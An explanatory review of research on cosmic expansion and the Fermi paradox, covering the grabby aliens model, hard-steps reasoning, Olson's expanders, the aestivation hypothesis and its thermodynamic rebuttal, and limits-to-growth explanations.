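A single dominant power could prevent the race without bargaining. JordanStone, who writes about space governance on an online forum, divides the contest for the long-term future into three stages, for control of the Earth, then the Sun, then the Galaxy. If no power dominates the Earth soon after superintelligent AI is developed, JordanStone expects one to emerge in space, because nothing on Earth could match the energy of a Dyson swarm. Even a country well behind economically might overtake the leader by starting a swarm first, perhaps in secret.

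Compounding growth makes this plausible. If two rivals both doubled their collectors every year, one with a five-year head start would have 32 times as many as the other until it ran out of sunlight or material. It could then stop others from launching. The lead would matter less if the heat limit slowed the leader, or if rivals noticed and interfered while the swarm was still small. Unlike the race between the stars, this contest gives people a strong reason to convert at least one star system, though they would build power stations and launchers more than computers.

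JordanStone therefore thinks the third stage matters little, but acknowledges that this may be a minority view. If Hanson is right that control fades with distance, a power that dominated the Sun would also have to keep its own colonists loyal after they left, though probably not for ever. Assadi points out that a world government could last a million years and still exist for only a small part of the future. But a million years is long enough to settle the whole Galaxy, even at the 29 per cent of light speed in the example above. If the government then collapsed, its successors might still fight over the stars already settled, but the nearest unclaimed ones would be in other galaxies.

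## Displacing other civilisations: the grabby aliens model

A civilisation that spread beyond the Milky Way to other galaxies would eventually meet others that had started elsewhere. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimated how common such civilisations are and how soon their territories will touch. They based their estimates on when humans appeared, the timing of life's history on Earth, and the fact that we see no alien territory in our sky. They conclude that expanding civilisations probably hold nearly half of the universe already.

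In their model, a grabby civilisation expands in every direction at a fixed speed and visibly changes the territory it takes. It keeps that territory for good unless another grabby civilisation displaces it, and no new grabby civilisation can start inside it. If nobody else arrives first, the chance that one has started in a given patch of space by time t is

(t / k)ⁿ.

The model has only three adjustable numbers: the speed of expansion, the power n and the timescale k, which sets how common grabby civilisations are.

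### Counting the hard steps

The power n comes from a model that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Carter supposed that evolution had to pass several steps, such as the origin of life, each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Evolution completes them all on only a few planets. With n of these "hard steps", the chance of finishing within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. If n is six, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, because a human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.

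On the lucky planets, each hard step takes the same time on average, however difficult it is, and the habitable time left after the last step has the same average length. Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate how many steps life on Earth has passed. They take the Earth's habitable period to be 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. With e steps, the average gap is 5.4 / (e + 1) billion years, so a gap of 1.1 billion implies about four steps. But life appeared only about 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable, which implies 12 or 13 steps. Both are rough estimates from a single planet. For patches of space containing many planets, the paper uses n = 6 as its middle estimate and treats anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

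### Why we look early

About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000. If their planets can support advanced life, the power law makes those planets far more likely than the Earth to produce it, and most civilisations should appear in the distant future.

A simplified example shows how strong the effect is. It assumes that all planets formed at the same time and stay habitable for 50 billion years, and that a civilisation like ours appears after 5 billion years. The last column adds a deadline by assuming that expanding civilisations take every planet after 6 billion years.

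| Hard steps | Civilisations that appear in the first 5 billion years | Half have appeared by | Share in the first 5 billion years, with a deadline at 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25 billion years | 83% |
| 2 | 1% | 35 billion years | 69% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 40 billion years | 58% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 45 billion years | 33% |

With six hard steps and no deadline, only one civilisation in a million would appear as early as ours. A deadline prevents the latecomers from ever appearing, so a third of the civilisations that do appear are as early as ours.

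The paper's fuller calculation allows for changing rates of star formation and a range of planet lifetimes. With six hard steps, we would be among the earliest 11 per cent or so even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets stay habitable for over a trillion years, we would be in the first 1 per cent under nearly all the assumptions Hanson and colleagues try. They take this as evidence that a deadline is coming, and grabby civilisations would impose one.

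### Half the universe, and nobody in sight

Hanson and colleagues estimate the timescale k from our current date in the universe's history. They assume that humans have some chance of starting a grabby civilisation within ten million years, and that our time and place are typical of those where one might start. The estimate doesn't require humans to actually start one. They compare this to judging, from the way things bounce on an unfamiliar planet, that you could jump 1.3 metres instead of the usual half a metre. You would learn about the planet's gravity even if you never jumped.

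The simulation places possible starting points for civilisations at random in space, with dates drawn from the power law. It deletes any that fall inside territory another civilisation already holds, and the remaining civilisations expand until they meet. Halving the speed of expansion halves the distances between civilisations but leaves the pattern otherwise unchanged, so the share of space they fill doesn't depend on their speed.

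The main estimates are that grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Most of these galaxies are small, and the Milky Way has as many stars as a thousand average ones. Neighbouring civilisations would start roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years apart, given the paper's density of galaxies. Our descendants could meet a grabby civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years; Durham University's *Scientists’ model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) gives roughly a billion. The table shows two of the paper's scenarios, with ranges covering the middle half of civilisations.

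| | Half light speed, n = 6 | Three-quarters light speed, n = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Start, in billions of years after the Big Bang (now is 13.8) | 15.3 to 21.2 | 13.5 to 16.0 |
| Time from start to first meeting | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |
| Share that can see another civilisation when they start | at least 75% | between 25% and 75% |

The last row explains why the paper infers a high speed. A typical alien territory would look much larger than the full Moon, so we could hardly miss one that looked clearly different. But if the frontier moves almost as fast as light, it arrives soon after it first becomes visible. Of all the starting points whose light could have reached us by now, the fraction whose frontier would also have arrived is (s/c)³, where s is the speed of expansion and c is the speed of light. This is one in eight at half the speed of light,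 and 73 per cent at 90 per cent of it. Observers like us must live where no frontier has arrived, and if expansion is fast, few such places have a view of one. The paper finds that speeds below about a third of light speed fit poorly with the fact that we see no alien territories, and concludes that grabby civilisations probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

A steady speed makes sense for colonists who stop, build and launch again, as in Hanson's earlier model of the frontier. It fits the Armstrong–Sandberg probes less well, because the expansion of the universe would slow a probe that coasted all the way to a distant galaxy.

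The model also limits how many quiet civilisations there can be. Hanson and colleagues use "quiet" for those that don't expand quickly, don't last or don't visibly change anything. If every grabby civilisation begins as a quiet one, there must be more than 10,000 quiet ones for each grabby one for us to expect that even one other has ever existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one there now, the ratio would have to exceed ten million, assuming that quiet civilisations last a million years. Finding many quiet civilisations in our galaxy would therefore suggest that few become grabby, which would make it less likely that our descendants will expand.

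### Olson's aggressive expanders

Hanson and colleagues describe their model as a modest variation on the work of the physicist S. Jay Olson, who had been modelling "aggressive expanders" since 2015. Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, writes the fraction of the universe still empty at time t as

g(t) = exp[ −∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′ ],

where f is the rate at which expanders start in a given volume and V is the volume that one starting at t′ has filled by t. The integral is the average number of expanders that would have reached a random point if they ignored one another. When that number is one, 37 per cent of space is still empty, and when it is three, only 5 per cent is. Kipping's equation for self-replicating probes has the same form.

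Instead of using hard steps, Olson bases f on the number of Earth-like planets that formed between 4.5 and 6 billion years earlier, so each planet has a short window to produce a civilisation. The rate in his formulas peaks about 11 billion years after the Big Bang, so humans don't look early. He sets the overall number of expanders by assuming that we arrived at the average time or somewhat late. He combines three such assumptions with nine speeds and three versions of f to get 81 scenarios.

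In nearly all of them, we would have to look at least 250 million light years away to expect to see one civilisation that had filled its galaxy. When expanders move at 90 per cent of light speed, we should expect to see fewer than one however far we look. This agrees quite well with the later model, which is reassuring because the two models treat evolution so differently. Fast expanders could be widespread and still out of sight whether or not evolution involves hard steps.

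Olson's *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017) also models what happens when two expanding civilisations meet. It assumes that the first to reach a galaxy owns all of it and that the two sides do not fight. If we saw a civilisation just beginning to expand three billion light years away and set out at once, its frontier would already be well on its way towards us, because its light would have taken so long to arrive. The table uses Olson's formula to show how much volume we would get if both sides expanded at the same speed. Volumes are in cubes one billion light years on a side.

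| Speed (share of light speed) | Volume we would get | Share of what we could have reached alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 290 | 55% |
| 50% | 860 | 35% |
| 75% | 1,350 | 16% |
| 90% | 910 | 6% |
| 99% | 120 | 0.6% |

Faster ships help us up to about three-quarters of light speed. Beyond that, we lose more from the other side's head start than we gain from the extra speed. Two such neighbours at right angles in the sky would hem us in on every side if all three civilisations expanded at the same speed, above 76 per cent of light speed.

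Other civilisations also change the argument about astronomical waste, because they would settle many of the galaxies we never reached. Whether that makes our absence less of a loss depends on what they would do with those galaxies.

### Which observers should we compare ourselves with?

The earliness argument treats humanity as a random draw from a group of civilisations, called a reference class. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook objects to Hanson and colleagues' choice of group, which implicitly includes only civilisations outside grabby territory. If it also included the inhabitants of that territory, who could vastly outnumber everyone else, a deadline would not make us typical, because most observers would live after it.

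We can also reason from our existence in more than one way. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were drawn at random from the observers in the reference class who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, we reason as if we were drawn from all possible observers, which favours universes with more observers like us. Suppose one possible universe has 10,000 civilisations, of which 1,000 resemble ours in date and surroundings, and a second has only us. Self-indication favours the first universe by 1,000 to 1, while self-sampling favours the second by 10 to 1, because only a tenth of the civilisations in the first resemble ours.

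Cook ran the model under both self-indication and self-sampling. With self-indication and his middle set of starting assumptions, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe is below 0.1 per cent, and grabby civilisations almost certainly lie in our future. With self-sampling and the reference class that Hanson and colleagues use, the probability that we are alone is 85 per cent, which is the opposite of their result.

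Much of the difference comes from dim stars. Cook's starting assumptions make it unlikely that planets stay habitable for much longer than the Earth. If planets don't last that long, we aren't early, and we need no deadline to explain our date. In the table of hard steps above, our date could be evidence that there are few steps or that no planet lasts for 50 billion years, rather than for a deadline. Cook adds that the paper changes its reference class, estimating the number of steps by comparing us with life on planets like the Earth, then judging our earliness against life on all planets.

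In his reply, *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson accepts that few steps or short-lived planets would also explain when we appeared, and says the paper always allowed for this. He objects that Cook's assumptions nearly rule out the alternative from the start. They put the median limit on planet lifetimes at about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the actual median lifetime at 5,000 billion. When Cook tried broader assumptions and required a limit of at least 30 billion years, the probability that we are alone fell to 59 per cent.

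The argument from earliness therefore depends heavily on whether planets of dim red stars can support advanced life. These planets have to orbit close to their star to stay warm, so one side may always face the star, and flares may damage the atmosphere. Hanson and colleagues reply that such problems matter much less on ocean worlds, and that dim stars would have to be almost completely lifeless to remove the puzzle of our earliness. Nobody knows whether they are, so earliness is only suggestive evidence for grabby civilisations.

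Self-indication supports the existence of grabby civilisations without relying on dim stars, but it also lowers the chance that we will become one. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021), by Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that the number of human-stage civilisations is proportional to how often they appear, multiplied by the fraction of space still empty. Expanding civilisations reduce that fraction, so observers like us are most numerous in a universe where many civilisations appear but few ever expand. In Cook's version of the calculation, someone who initially considers a 1-in-10 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming grabby equally plausible should end up considering the second 100 times as likely as the first.

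Kipping gets a similar balance from a simpler model with no hard steps. If civilisations appear in proportion to the rate at which they launch runaway probes, self-indication favours a universe about 63 per cent full. He cautions that this is only a rough weighting and that philosophers have no settled theory of this kind of reasoning.

### Were the steps really hard?

In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) question the power law itself. They propose that evolution may not have required any improbable steps. In their account, complex cells, animals and humans could each evolve only once the Earth's surface had become suitable for them, and humans appeared late because the surface took geological ages to change. Researchers often classify a step as hard because it happened only once, but a trait can also look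 unique because every other lineage that evolved it has died out. Eight published lists of candidate steps range from 2 to 10 entries, and only the origin of life and the appearance of humans are on all of them.

If Mills and colleagues are right, extra billions of years would give long-lived planets much less of an advantage, and the earliness puzzle would shrink. They offer a testable alternative to hard steps and don't claim to have disproved them. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends the older view, partly on the grounds that rare intelligence is the simplest explanation for why we see no aliens. That argument is reasonable in general, but it gives the grabby model little extra support, because the model already uses the absence of visible aliens to estimate expansion speed.

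Expanders would also be no less of a threat to latecomers if civilisations evolved more easily. There would be more civilisations, and so more chances for one to start expanding. Our existence would then be harder to explain unless almost none of them expanded.

### Expansion as an assumption

The model assumes that some civilisations expand steadily and indefinitely. In its defence, Hanson and colleagues note that species and cultures on Earth have tended to spread into new territory when they could, and that competition at a frontier favours fast colonists. They also argue that uncoordinated local setbacks rarely stop a spread over very large distances. Olson argues that a civilisation that has already filled a galaxy has shown it has the means and desire to continue. He adds that even a species of monks might build a badly designed superintelligence that expanded on its own.

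These arguments make expansion plausible for a few civilisations, which is all the model requires. They give less support to the idea that civilisations would keep their territory for ever. The model defines territory as permanent, so it cannot be evidence that territory would last. Hanson and colleagues suggest that later versions could let parts of a civilisation die or stop growing, and dead regions might leave room for newcomers and weaken the deadline. Olson assumes that all expanders behave alike, and suggests that the limits of technology might act as an "attractor state" that pushes them towards the same speed, though this would tell us little about what they build.

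Expansion might also be hard to see. Vinding (2024), in *Silent cosmic rulers*, describes aliens who spread widely without visibly changing their territory or immediately preventing life there, though they restrict how new civilisations develop. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* likewise argues that the grabby model constrains the number of expanding civilisations more than their visibility. If that is right, we can't use our empty sky to infer their speed, and we might already live inside someone's territory.

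Hanson and colleagues consider part of this possibility. If alien territory looked only slightly different, astronomers might find its borders as long circular arcs across the sky. But they assume that we would notice if we were inside it. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) similarly concludes from the original model that we should search regions far from us.

### Territory without computers

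The model requires grabby territory to look different but doesn't specify what the inhabitants do with it. Hanson and colleagues reason that large-scale resource use tends to change how a place looks. Computers around every star would do that, but so would farms, mines or mirrors. Olson's 2015 model is more specific about energy, since it allows expanders to turn part of the matter they reach into radiation. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that enough of this conversion would alter the expansion of the universe. But Olson's equations would be the same whether the energy ran computers or was wasted.

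Kipping's version requires only that observers like us stop arising, not that anything visibly changes. Hanson and colleagues mention an extreme case in which a civilisation triggers vacuum decay, a hypothetical shift of space to a lower-energy state. The decay would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, displacing every later civilisation in its path and leaving nothing that could compute.

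## Waiting for a colder universe: the aestivation hypothesis

A civilisation that has taken a large territory doesn't have to use it straight away. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that some old civilisations have spread widely, secured their resources and then shut nearly everything down to wait for a colder universe, where the same energy will allow far more computing. They call this aestivation, after the sleep of some animals through a hot summer, and offer it as a possible answer to Fermi's question. If they are right, civilisations may have expanded all around us long ago but will do most of their computing in the far future.

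The idea applies to civilisations that care how much computing they do in total, and hardly care when they do it. Wiblin and Harris (2018) explain the appeal in *Where are the aliens?*, which introduces a podcast interview with Sandberg. They say that if computation produces conscious minds, doing twice as much of it is like living twice as long.

### Where the factor of 10³⁰ comes from

The Landauer limit, kT ln 2, is proportional to temperature, and even a reversible computer can't avoid it entirely, because it has to correct errors and create blank memory. The heat from erasing bits has to go somewhere. The coldest place available to everyone is the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, which is now at 2.7 kelvin. As space expands, it stretches this radiation and cools it. In the long run the temperature falls exponentially:

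T(t) = T₀ e^(−Ht)

Here T₀ is today's temperature, t is the time from now and H is the long-run rate of expansion. The cooling eventually stops, because a universe whose expansion is accelerating has a horizon beyond which nothing can ever reach us, and that horizon gives off faint radiation at a constant temperature. Sandberg and colleagues put it at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The gain from waiting is the ratio of the two temperatures:

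2.7 / (2.67 × 10⁻³⁰) ≈ 10³⁰

The temperature has to halve about 100 times to get there, which they expect to take 1.4 trillion years, or 100 times the present age of the universe.

| Background temperature | When | Least energy to erase a bit | Erasures per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 K | Today | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules | 4 × 10²² |
| 10⁻⁸ K | In a few hundred billion years | 10⁻³¹ joules | 10³¹ |
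| 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | In 1.4 trillion years | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules | 4 × 10⁵² |

By this estimate, converting the Earth's mass into energy at the end of the wait would power about 100 times as many erasures as converting the whole observable universe today.

A working computer warms itself, however, so it could get the full gain only by running very slowly. Sandberg and colleagues consider one the size of a supercluster, about 330 million light years across. At close to 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, it would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. The civilisation might not have time to compute that slowly, since some theories predict that protons decay. If it had to use up all the supercluster's ordinary matter within 10³³ years, the computer would have to run at 7.6 millionths of a kelvin. That is about 350,000 times colder than today's background, so the gain would be about 350,000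 instead of 10³⁰.

The gain also requires computers that work close to the Landauer limit. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, roughly four million times the limit at 2.7 kelvin. If computers used that much energy per operation at every temperature, a colder universe would bring no gain.

The proposal builds on *Time Without End*, in which Dyson (1979) asked whether life could continue for ever on a finite store of energy. In a simple version of his scheme, a civilisation uses half its remaining energy in each period of activity, then hibernates until the temperature of the universe has halved. The next period has half as much energy, but each thought takes half as much, so the number of thoughts is the same. If the universe kept cooling, this could continue for ever, with longer and longer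 hibernations. The scheme fails because the universe's expansion is accelerating, as astronomers discovered in the 1990s, so the temperature will stop falling after about 100 halvings. By then the civilisation would have had about 50 times as many thoughts as if it had used all its energy at the start. On the same assumptions, saving all the energy until the end would give 10³⁰ times as many, which is why Sandberg and colleagues recommend a single, very long hibernation.

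### Patience and guards

A civilisation that waits has to be extremely patient. The gain grows only as fast as the universe cools, so waiting 1.4 trillion years for a factor of 10³⁰ means an average growth of about one part in 20 billion a year. A civilisation should start computing now if it discounts the future faster than that, or if its yearly risk of losing everything is greater.

Sandberg and colleagues reply that a mind that can switch itself off doesn't experience the wait, and that an old civilisation may have little left to learn from the present universe. These points address impatience. To address danger, they rely on backups and cite a result that a system which keeps slowly adding spare copies has some chance of lasting indefinitely. Some chance of survival is enough to make waiting worthwhile if the gain is 10³⁰, but perhaps not if it is 350,000.

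The hypothesis also requires that some civilisations matured long before ours and could spread over large volumes of space, which Armstrong and Sandberg's earlier work on probes supports. Members of such a civilisation must agree to sleep, and none may wake early to use the shared resources. The civilisation must also be able to defend its territory against outsiders. Sandberg and colleagues suggest leaving automatic guards to stop both newcomers and members who wake early from wasting resources, for example by banning self-replicating probes.

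If a sleeping civilisation left guards, other species wouldn't all need to sleep too. It would be enough for one old civilisation to enforce quiet across its territory and for us to live inside it. In *The Aestivation hypothesis*, a popular outline of the idea, Sandberg and Ćirković note that we could test this by launching self-replicating probes and seeing whether anyone stops us, though they warn that this "may of course be rather dangerous".

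Finally, the sleepers have to be hard to see. A typical star turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into light over its lifetime, so a civilisation able to convert matter completely into energy could let the stars shine and lose very little. One that relied on fusion would lose most of its fuel that way, so it would have to put out the stars or enclose them. A commenter in a forum discussion of *That is not dead which can eternal lie* pointed out an inconsistency even in the first case. If the lost starlight is too trivial to collect, it is unclear why the guards would mind someone else collecting it. They might still object to newcomers who took the matter as well.

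Sandberg doesn't think aestivation is the most likely explanation. In the popular outline, he says that aliens probably don't exist or are very far away, but if this is wrong, aestivation is fairly plausible.

### One bit for one bit

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that this calculation measures the wrong resource. They point out that a computer uses up negentropy, not energy, which is never destroyed. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature.

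The simplest store of negentropy is a large memory full of zeros. When an error appears, the computer swaps the faulty bit for a zero from the store. In principle the swap needs no energy, and it uses up one zero whatever the temperature of the sky.

A difference in temperature works just as well. Suppose a civilisation has two one-kilogram blocks of rock, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, and a memory that is filling up with random errors. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each block takes 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin.

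1. An ideal heat engine lets heat flow from the hot block to the cold one and turns part of it into work.
2. The work drives a machine that resets the memory to zeros and pushes the memory's entropy, along with the energy of the work, into the cold block as heat.
3. The hot block cools and the cold one warms, until both reach 250 kelvin and the engine stops.

No energy has left the blocks, but their entropy has risen by about 446 joules per kelvin. If they had simply touched, they would have ended at the same temperature with the same rise in entropy, and the civilisation would have gained nothing from it. With the engine, all the extra entropy comes from the memory. The number of bits erased is

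(S_max − S) / (k ln 2),

where S is the blocks' entropy at the start and S_max is the most they can hold with that energy. This comes to about 4.7 × 10²⁵ bits. The background temperature appears nowhere in the formula, so the civilisation gets the same number today as in a trillion years.

Sandberg and colleagues get a different answer because, as Bennett and colleagues reconstruct it, their argument assumes an unusual fuel that can supply a great deal of work but can't absorb any entropy. All the entropy must therefore go into the cosmic background. The background already has as much entropy as its energy allows, so it can accept more only if it also receives heat, in the amount set by Landauer's principle. The argument for waiting is correct under that assumption, but the real universe is full of things at different temperatures, such as stars, planets and dust, and these differences can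 absorb entropy now.

### When waiting would pay

Once both blocks are at 250 kelvin, they can't erase any more bits by themselves. But they are still warmer than the sky, and a second engine could run on that difference. By Bennett and colleagues' formula, running this engine against today's sky would erase about 1.8 × 10²⁸ bits, while waiting until the sky is at its coldest would raise that to about 2 × 10⁵⁸.

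A greedy civilisation can't get the larger number by starting now and continuing as the sky cools. After the first round, its blocks are as cold as the sky, and each further drop in the sky's temperature creates only a tiny temperature difference to exploit. If it acts twice as often, each round yields a quarter as much, so the total from these later rounds halves, and it approaches zero as the rounds become more frequent.

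Even this doesn't force the civilisation to sleep. It can build an insulated box containing only radiation at the temperature of the sky, and use the box as its new cold block. The entropy then stays in the box instead of escaping into space, so the civilisation can retrieve it later and undo the transfer. When the box has warmed up, the civilisation can build another if it can find matter for the walls.

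Bennett and colleagues therefore conclude that waiting benefits a civilisation only after it has gained enough control over all the matter it can reach to stop that matter from wasting negentropy, and has used up all the differences within it. By then its part of the universe would have settled to a uniform temperature, which is not what we see in the sky.

This nearly reverses the original argument. The cooling sky gives a civilisation an extra reason to expand, since even cold, burnt-out rock is useful for building boxes. It also means that a shining star continuously loses usable negentropy as its light escapes into cold space. A civilisation that wanted the most computation would want to enclose the stars or shut them down early, which makes an untouched sky harder to explain.

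The incentive isn't specific to computers, though. Bennett and colleagues say it applies equally to a civilisation that wants to arrange galaxies as works of art and loses energy to friction. It gives anyone with unlimited plans a reason to take control of matter.

### The argument since 2019

The disagreement predates both papers. In the mailing list discussion *for the fermi paradox fans*, Hanson (2014) told Sandberg that the scarce resource was negentropy. Sandberg accepted that a blank memory could absorb errors, but asked how anyone could reversibly dump a bit into the cosmic background. He also suspected that making blank memory would take more energy now than in the colder future.

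In the popular outline, Sandberg and Ćirković concede that aestivation is "pointless" if natural pools of negentropy exist, but say that none are known. They may have been thinking of something like a ready-made blank memory. The reply looks decisive on this point, because the two blocks of rock show that a temperature difference is enough, and every star surrounded by cold space provides one.

Sandberg and his co-authors don't seem to have published a formal answer. In a later interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Sandberg still imagined a contract to be woken in a trillion years, but as an example of a very long-term promise. Other researchers now count resources in both ways. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) allows a civilisation to dispose of entropy in a stock of low-entropy matter as well as in a heat sink, much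 as Bennett and colleagues would. *Slysh haloes* (2026) repeats the argument that a fixed energy budget goes further in the cold, but its civilisations reach the cold by moving their computers away from the star, so they don't need to wait.

A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that a real civilisation could never fully reverse its erasures, because some heat always leaks out. Every erasure at today's temperatures would then slightly reduce the later bonus. This is a fair criticism of the ideal engines, but as the same reader acknowledged, a civilisation that did nothing would lose negentropy too, because hot and cold things left alone drift towards the same temperature.

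Bennett and colleagues also have doubts about their own model, which treats the background as an endless heat sink. A finite region may contain too little radiation to absorb much entropy, and they say this could undermine both sides' conclusions. The model also leaves out the finite size of atoms and the limits of insulation, so the bonus for waiting might not exist even after a civilisation had used everything else.

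In Overcoming Bias' *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson notes that each step of a reversible computation wastes less negentropy if the computer takes longer over it. A civilisation trying to conserve negentropy might therefore compute very slowly, but it should start as soon as it can, to have more time. Hanson adds that it would have to stay fairly active anyway to watch for attacks.

Some civilisations might still choose to wait, either to finish securing their territory first or because they like the idea of living in a later era. But some of their members or neighbours might not share that preference, and those who didn't would have no thermodynamic reason to wait while the stars are still hot.

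## Restraint and exploration: reasons to leave stars alone

A civilisation with no thermodynamic reason to wait might still decide that it has enough. One reason to expect this is that growth at a steady percentage cannot last. At 2 per cent a year, humanity's energy use would rise from today's level to the Sun's total output in about 1,550 years. Energy use has recently grown slightly faster, doubling in 30 years, and Wright and colleagues calculate that at this rate it would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 400 years. Using that much energy from sources other than sunlight would also warm the planet by about 50 kelvin.

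Beyond a single star, the speed of light makes the same pace impossible. In 2002 C. R. McInnes named this the "light cage" limit. If a civilisation's energy use is proportional to the volume of space it holds, growth at a rate g requires the radius R of its territory to grow at gR/3. This reaches the speed of light, c, when

R = 3c / g.

A civilisation growing at 2 per cent a year would reach its limit at 150 light years. Hart counted 100 stars within 20 light years of the Sun, and at that density a sphere with a radius of 150 light years would contain about 42,000. A civilisation that kept up the pace would fill it some 540 years after outgrowing the Sun. If its ships travelled at a tenth of light speed, it would reach its limit at 15 light years, with about 40 stars.

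McInnes expected a civilisation at the limit either to collapse or to agree to slow down. But growth could also slow without a decision to slow it. Once the territory is 10,000 light years in radius, even a frontier moving at light speed adds only 0.03 per cent a year. The light cage therefore allows a civilisation to keep expanding at a steady speed, but not to keep growing by the same percentage each year.

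### The sustainability solution

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, propose that we see no sign of other civilisations because none can sustain exponential or similarly fast growth. In their account, civilisations that try eventually collapse, and the survivors grow slowly, perhaps too slowly to have reached us yet.

Haqq-Misra and Baum dispute Hart's comparison with the way people filled the Earth. They argue that human expansion has often ended badly, as on Easter Island, where they think resource depletion contributed to a large fall in population. They add that some peoples, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, have not expanded exponentially. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) develops this point from the environmental humanities, arguing that the usual picture of expanding aliens treats history as a series of colonial conquests and so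 misrepresents most of the societies people have lived in.

Haqq-Misra and Baum conclude that the silence would be evidence against civilisations that keep growing exponentially, but that slow-growing ones could still exist, as could the remains of a "graveyard civilisation" that once filled the Galaxy. They also allow that a civilisation might safely grow until it had colonised its whole solar system. In that case, a sustainable civilisation might still convert its own star.

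Wright and colleagues object that this argument confuses the growth of each settlement with the spread of settlements. When early humans left Africa, the number of tribes could increase even if no single tribe grew for long. In their model of the Galaxy, each colony launches one ship every 10,000 years. The ships travel at only 30 kilometres a second and have a range of about 33 light years. Stars drift past one another, which brings new ones within range, and the colonies fill the Galaxy in 100 million to a billion years. Sustainability would help them spread, because stable colonies would last long enough to keep launching ships.

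This is a strong reply about expansion, but it does little to answer the case against converting star systems. Wright and colleagues accept that a galaxy's total energy use might be quite low if only frugal civilisations last. The Milky Way could then have settlers around many of its stars but no Dyson swarms.

### One exception is enough

Hart had anticipated explanations based on behaviour and objected that they have to cover every civilisation at every stage of its history. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet orbiting Vega had no interest in space travel in 600,000 BC. They might have felt differently a thousand years later, and their lack of interest would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair.

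If N civilisations decide independently, and each has a probability e > 0 of expanding, the chance that none expands is (1 − e)ᴺ, which falls towards zero as N grows.

| Number of civilisations | Chance that none expands if e is 1% | Largest e that leaves an even chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1 in 15 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 in 145 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 1 in 144,000 |

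*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) applies the same reasoning to self-destruction. If 99 per cent of civilisations annihilated themselves, the survivors would leave the puzzle almost unchanged. Restraint is even less likely to last if civilisations can change their minds. One that reconsidered expansion every 10,000 years for 100 million years would have to decide against it 10,000 times. Restraint is easier to believe if only a few civilisations have ever existed, but Wright and colleagues point out that this amounts to accepting Hart's conclusion that intelligent life is rare.

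However, the formula assumes that the decisions are independent and that nobody stops an exception from succeeding. An exception that expands might also leave the stars alone. The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that nobody travels. It leads to a converted galaxy only if at least one traveller also wants a great deal of energy and is free to take it.

### Burnout or homeostasis

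Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, try to meet the objection with a mechanism that every technological civilisation would encounter. They start from research on cities by Bettencourt and colleagues, which found that wages, patents, crime and disease all rise faster than population. They rise roughly as Nᵝ, where N is the population and β is about 1.2. The corresponding equation for a city's growth is

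dN/dt = (Y₀/E)Nᵝ − (R/E)N.

Here Y₀ sets how much the city produces, R is what it takes to maintain one person, and E is what it takes to add one. If β is greater than 1, the equation gives an infinite population after a finite time. Since that is impossible, the city must either run out of resources or change how it works before then.

If we ignore the resources needed to maintain people, the time left before a crisis is 1 / [(β − 1) × the present growth rate]. A city growing at 2 per cent a year, with β at 1.2, has 250 years. A major innovation can avert the crisis, but a larger population then has less time before the next one. The table assumes that only the population changes.

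| Population at the restart, relative to the first city | Years until the next crisis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 250 |
| 10 | 158 |
| 1,000 | 63 |
| 1 million | 16 |

Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the whole Earth into something like one city. If so, crises will eventually arrive faster than anyone can invent solutions, and civilisation will burn out. The alternative is a "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation recognises the danger and gives up growth for stability. They cite small precedents: the ban on chemicals that destroy ozone, the 1982 moratorium on whaling, and the fall in the number of nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000. A civilisation would stop expanding in either case, although they don't rule out that one could avoid both outcomes and keep growing.

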